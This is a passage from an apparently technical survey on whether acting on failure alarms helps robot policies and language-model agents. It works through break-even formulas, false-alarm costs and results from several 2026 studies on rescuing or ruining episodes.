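- **Simple baselines.** A clock and each task's failure rate should go through the same calibration and test as the validator. If the validator uses images, a version without them is also worth testing. In 1,248 episodes of fixed length, *EgoOddball* found that adding image information to the robot's state and actions raised AUROC by only 0.0035, far below the 0.02 set beforehand as a useful gain.
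- **Alarm times.** The report should show when alarms came relative to the onset of failure, including the time needed to compute them, and count failures without an alarm.

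## Whether acting on an alarm helps

A validator with good error rates can still make a robot less successful, because an alarm is only useful if the robot's response to it helps. The response may come too late to save a failing episode, or it may ruin an episode that would have succeeded. In the earlier example of 100 attempts by the carton robot, the validator flagged 8 of the 10 failures and 9 of the 90 successes. Suppose the robot responds to every alarm by putting the carton down and starting again. If this saves 2 of the flagged failures but ruins 3 of the flagged successes, the robot completes 89 attempts instead of 90.

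### Rescued and ruined episodes

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express this tradeoff as a formula. Let p be the failure rate without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and b the share of successes that it ruins. Intervention changes the success rate by

pr − (1 − p)b

Intervention helps when p, the fraction of attempts that fail, is greater than b/(r + b). For the carton robot, r is 20% and b is 3.3%, so the threshold is about 14%. Only 10% of its attempts fail, so intervention doesn't help.

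Acting on alarms can gain little when the policy is already reliable. On one group of simulated tasks in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, π0.5 succeeded 124 times for every failure, so ruining 1% of the successes would outweigh rescuing every failure.

The same alarm can help or harm depending on the response. In that study, an alarm makes the arm reverse its recent movements before the policy tries again. On a group of long tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 94.7% of episodes without help. At an alarm threshold of 0.9, a fixed retreat of 50 steps raised this rate by 0.8 percentage points. A retreat of 50 to 150 steps, which ended early if the failure score fell far enough, lowered it by 1.9 points. The longer retreats may have used up too much of the step limit. *RESETTLE* (2026) reports a similar problem, where some recoveries began with too few steps left to finish the task. The best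 settings raised success by 1.6 points for π0.5 and by 7.4 points for SmolVLA, which failed far more often.

In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often intervening rescued a failure and how often it lost a success. The language model GPT-6 Astra supervised a robot policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, in 200 simulated kitchen scenes. When the robot stalled or chose the wrong object, Astra reworded the instruction, and if that failed it could briefly control the arm. With Astra supervising, the robot succeeded in 104 of the 115 scenes where it had succeeded alone and in 37 of the 85 where it had failed, so its success rate rose from 57.5% to 70.5%. At the same rescue rate, a policy that already succeeds 95% of the time would have to keep about 98% of its successes to break even.

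Some of these changes were probably chance. When Shen and colleagues repeated the original instruction at intervals, without Astra, the robot gained 17 scenes and lost 19. The effect of an intervention is even harder to establish on a physical robot, because nobody can rerun an episode from exactly the same state. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) reports assembly trials in which a software agent took over when the policy stalled, and notes that the trials do not show how often the same episodes would have succeeded without help.

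### Which failures could still be saved

In RESCUE, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues address this problem by restoring saved simulator states. They ran 1,562 episodes with π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, and 262 of the episodes failed. The method has four steps:

1. Save the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps, whenever one action chunk ends and the next begins.
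2. Restore a saved state and let the policy continue, with small random disturbances to the arm's movements. Repeat this 4 times, or 16 times if the result is close.
3. Restore the same state and run a scripted recovery before the policy resumes. The arm freezes, lowers and releases any object it was gripping, and draws back.
4. Call the state recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success is at least 50%. With 16 tries, this takes at least 10 successes.

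There were 128,340 of these reruns, or branches. Each kept the original limit of 220 steps, so a recovery that started at step 150 had 70 steps left. The table shows how many failed episodes had at least one recoverable state.

| Test condition | Failures | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable by script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
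| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate noise added to actions | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, more noise added to actions | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first condition, 34 of the 66 failures were recoverable if the robot could choose between continuing and running the script. For the other 32, neither response was good enough at any saved state. Continuing can save a failed episode only because the random disturbances change what happens next. Without them, continuing saved none of the 61 failures that the researchers could replay exactly, while the script still worked for 31. With noisy actions, the script did worse than continuing, perhaps because it interrupted a policy that could often recover by itself.

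The chance to recover usually ended early. In the first condition, the last recoverable state came at a median of step 44 for continuing and step 64 for the script. One validator, which measures how long the robot's hand has stayed almost still, raised its alarms on failures at step 133 on average. Alarms at random times also came too late in about 73% of the recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures, so late alarms don't necessarily mean that a validator is bad.

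A late alarm can still help if the policy responds quickly. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the camera images with a prediction of what the current action chunk should cause. After an alarm, the policy rewrites the rest of the chunk, which takes about 0.3 seconds. From the same simulated states, rewriting rescued 16.9% of episodes and ruined 2.8%, while waiting for the chunk to end rescued 7.4% and ruined 4.8%. In episodes without deliberate disturbances, rewriting raised the success rate from 61.4% to 68.9%.

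### The break-even false-alarm rate

Stopping a hopeless episode can still save time. RESCUE calculates when this is worthwhile if the robot responds to every alarm by stopping, resetting the scene and starting again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues use one reset as the unit for comparison and assume that the time for a typical successful episode is equivalent to 0.1 resets.

A failed episode needs a reset whether or not the validator stops it, so an early stop saves only the remaining steps. Let p be the failure rate, d the share of failures that the validator flags, and c the cost of one step. If failures last T_f steps and the alarm comes at step t_d, the average saving per attempt is

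p · d · c(T_f − t_d)

A false alarm stops an attempt that would have succeeded at step T_s. The robot pays 1 for the reset and an average of C to complete the task from a new start, where C is the usual cost per completed task without a validator. It avoids only the steps between the false alarm, at t_a, and T_s. With a false-alarm rate of f, the average extra cost per attempt is

(1 − p) · f · [1 + C − c(T_s − t_a)]

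Setting the two equal gives the break-even rate:

f* = p/(1 − p) · d · c(T_f − t_d) / [1 + C − c(T_s − t_a)]

For the validator that detects a still hand, tested with OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, the published values are:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Failure rate, p | 13.72% |
| Share of failures flagged, d | 87.9% |
| Length of failures, T_f | 220 steps |
| Alarm time on failures, t_d | 133.0 steps |
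| Natural length of interrupted successes, T_s | 116.0 steps |
| Time of false alarms, t_a | 61.9 steps |
| Cost per task without a validator, C | 0.2972 resets |

The median success takes 97 steps, so c is 0.1/97, or about 0.001 resets. In 1,000 attempts, the validator stops about 121 of the 137 failures. Each stop saves 87 steps, or 0.09 resets, so together the stops save 10.8 resets. Each false alarm loses 1 + 0.297 − 0.056, or 1.24 resets. The savings therefore offset about 8.7 false alarms among the 863 successes, a false alarm rate of 1.01%.

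The actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%, which produced about 63 false alarms per 1,000 attempts and led to 78 resets. After subtracting the resets saved and dividing by the roughly 800 attempts that still succeed, the validator adds 0.0835 resets per completed task (95% confidence interval 0.029 to 0.139), an increase of 28%. For π0.5, the break-even false-alarm rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

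Even a validator that flagged every failure at the first step would help only if it raised few false alarms. It would save all 220 steps of each failure, equivalent to 0.23 resets, but a false alarm wastes more than five times as much, and successes are more than six times as common as failures. The break-even false-alarm rate is 2.8% to 3.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0% to 2.4% for π0.5, depending on when the false alarms come and which successes they interrupt. A validator with a false-alarm rate of 5%, a common target, would waste more than it saved in both conditions.

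### Good detection scores, higher costs

The usual measures mostly failed to reveal these losses. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested five kinds of validator in up to four conditions, for 15 combinations in all. They used five measures, which were three versions of AUROC, AUCPDT, and whether alarms came before the last recoverable state. A validator passed on a measure if the 95% confidence interval was entirely better than a reference value, such as 0.5 for AUROC. The validators passed in 61 of 75 cases, but none of the 15 combinations passed when the criterion was a lower cost than never intervening.

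An artificial validator that received the true outcome of each episode passed the cost test in all four conditions, so the test was possible to pass. However, the 75 verdicts overlap, so they are not independent evidence. Episode length also inflated some of the AUROCs.

Scripted recovery reduced the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13 compared with resetting. But even with scripted recovery, no validator was clearly better than never intervening in the two LIBERO-Plus conditions. Choosing thresholds to minimize cost didn't help either. In five of eight cases, the threshold with the lowest cost on the validation data produced no alarms on the test data.

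### When failures are common or expensive

Intervening sometimes helped when noise made the policy fail more often, but a high failure rate did not guarantee a benefit. In three of six tests with added noise, a validator modelled on SAFE led to fewer resets per completed task than never intervening. The largest reduction was 0.043 resets per completed task, at a failure rate of 34%. Each test included only three tasks that were absent from training, so the result may not hold for others. With more noise, the validator that detects a still hand had a false-alarm rate of 9.7%, within the 9.6% to 10.3% range that an otherwise perfect detector could have without increasing resets. It still added 0.26 resets per completed task because it missed some failures and flagged others late.

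The weight given to time made little difference to the main OpenVLA-OFT result. The validator still lost when the time for a typical successful episode counted as anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5 resets. The consequences of a failure matter much more. RESCUE used only simulation, and all 262 failures were timeouts, so a failure meant only lost time and a reset. A real robot might also injure someone, for example by dropping a carton on their foot.

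Suppose each undetected failure also causes damage worth M resets, and an alarm always comes in time to prevent it. A correct alarm then saves an additional M. A false alarm also becomes more expensive, because the new attempt may itself end in damage. The break-even rate becomes

f* = p/(1 − p) · d[c(T_f − t_d) + M] / [1 + C + Mp/(1 − p) − c(T_s − t_a)]

With the OpenVLA-OFT values, this gives:

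| Damage per undetected failure, M | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 resets | 1.0% |
| 0.5 resets | 6.2% |
| 1 reset | 10.9% |
| 5 resets | 34.9% |
| 10 resets | 49.8% |

The validator's actual rate of 7.25% becomes worthwhile once the damage exceeds about 0.6 resets. But an alarm at step 133 may come after the carton has fallen. If only half of the correct alarms come in time to prevent the damage, the break-even rate for M = 1 falls from 10.9% to 5.9%, and the validator is again not worthwhile. An operator therefore needs to know when the damage happens as well as how large it is. For robots that move loose parts on a carrier, *PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) marks the latest time at which an intervention can still prevent each failure.

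### Accurate critics and language-model agents

The same problem affects language-model agents. Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model as a critic that predicts, at each step, whether an agent will fail. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.94. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

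The table shows success rates when the system undid actions on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. The last column is an estimate for a perfect critic that interrupts only runs that would otherwise fail.

| Agent | No critic | Trained critic | Perfect critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 64.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 68.7% | 75.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 68.0% |

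Even perfect prediction would add only 4 to 8 points, because the agents rarely turned a failing run into a success after an interruption. The trained critic did the most harm to MiniMax-M2.1. Repeated interruptions used up its step limit, raising the share of questions it left unanswered from 3% to 46%. Interruptions also did harm when the system made them at random, about as often as the critic would have. Under these random interruptions, Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 49% of questions.

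Intervention did slightly better on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks on which the agents usually failed. The best result came from warnings, which raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. In a 50-task pilot, intervention had rescued 12% of the failures and ruined 56% of the successes, so the break-even failure rate was 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The agent failed on 89% of the pilot tasks, so the pilot had predicted a gain. Vasudev and colleagues recommend such a pilot before deployment, but this one had so few successes that its estimate of the share ruined by intervention is very uncertain.

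The paper's explanation of the differences between agents is less well supported than the success rates. Its appendix lists 58 rescued tasks and only 13 ruined ones for GLM-4.7 on HotPotQA and a second benchmark, GAIA, yet intervention did not raise the model's average success rate on either.

A better approach is to predict the effect of intervening instead of the risk of failure. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) restored earlier points in ALFWorld runs and compared three choices: continue, hand over to an expert, or quit. Among the points with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over was best for 46% and quitting for 48%. No threshold on the risk score can reliably separate these cases, because they are mixed across the whole range of scores. Zhang and colleagues then trained a controller on the results of all three choices. On 300 new tasks, with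 GPT-5.4 taking over when asked, this controller handed over 35% of the time and 45% of the tasks succeeded. A controller based on failure risk handed over 48% of the time, but only 37% of its tasks succeeded.

*ForkCast* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots. Before each action chunk, it compares the predicted progress from continuing, moving the camera for a better view, and planning a new path for the arm. It needs no alarm threshold, because it intervenes only when an alternative looks better than continuing. On five simulated tasks with hidden or slipping objects, it raised π0.5's success rate from 13.3% to 30.0%.
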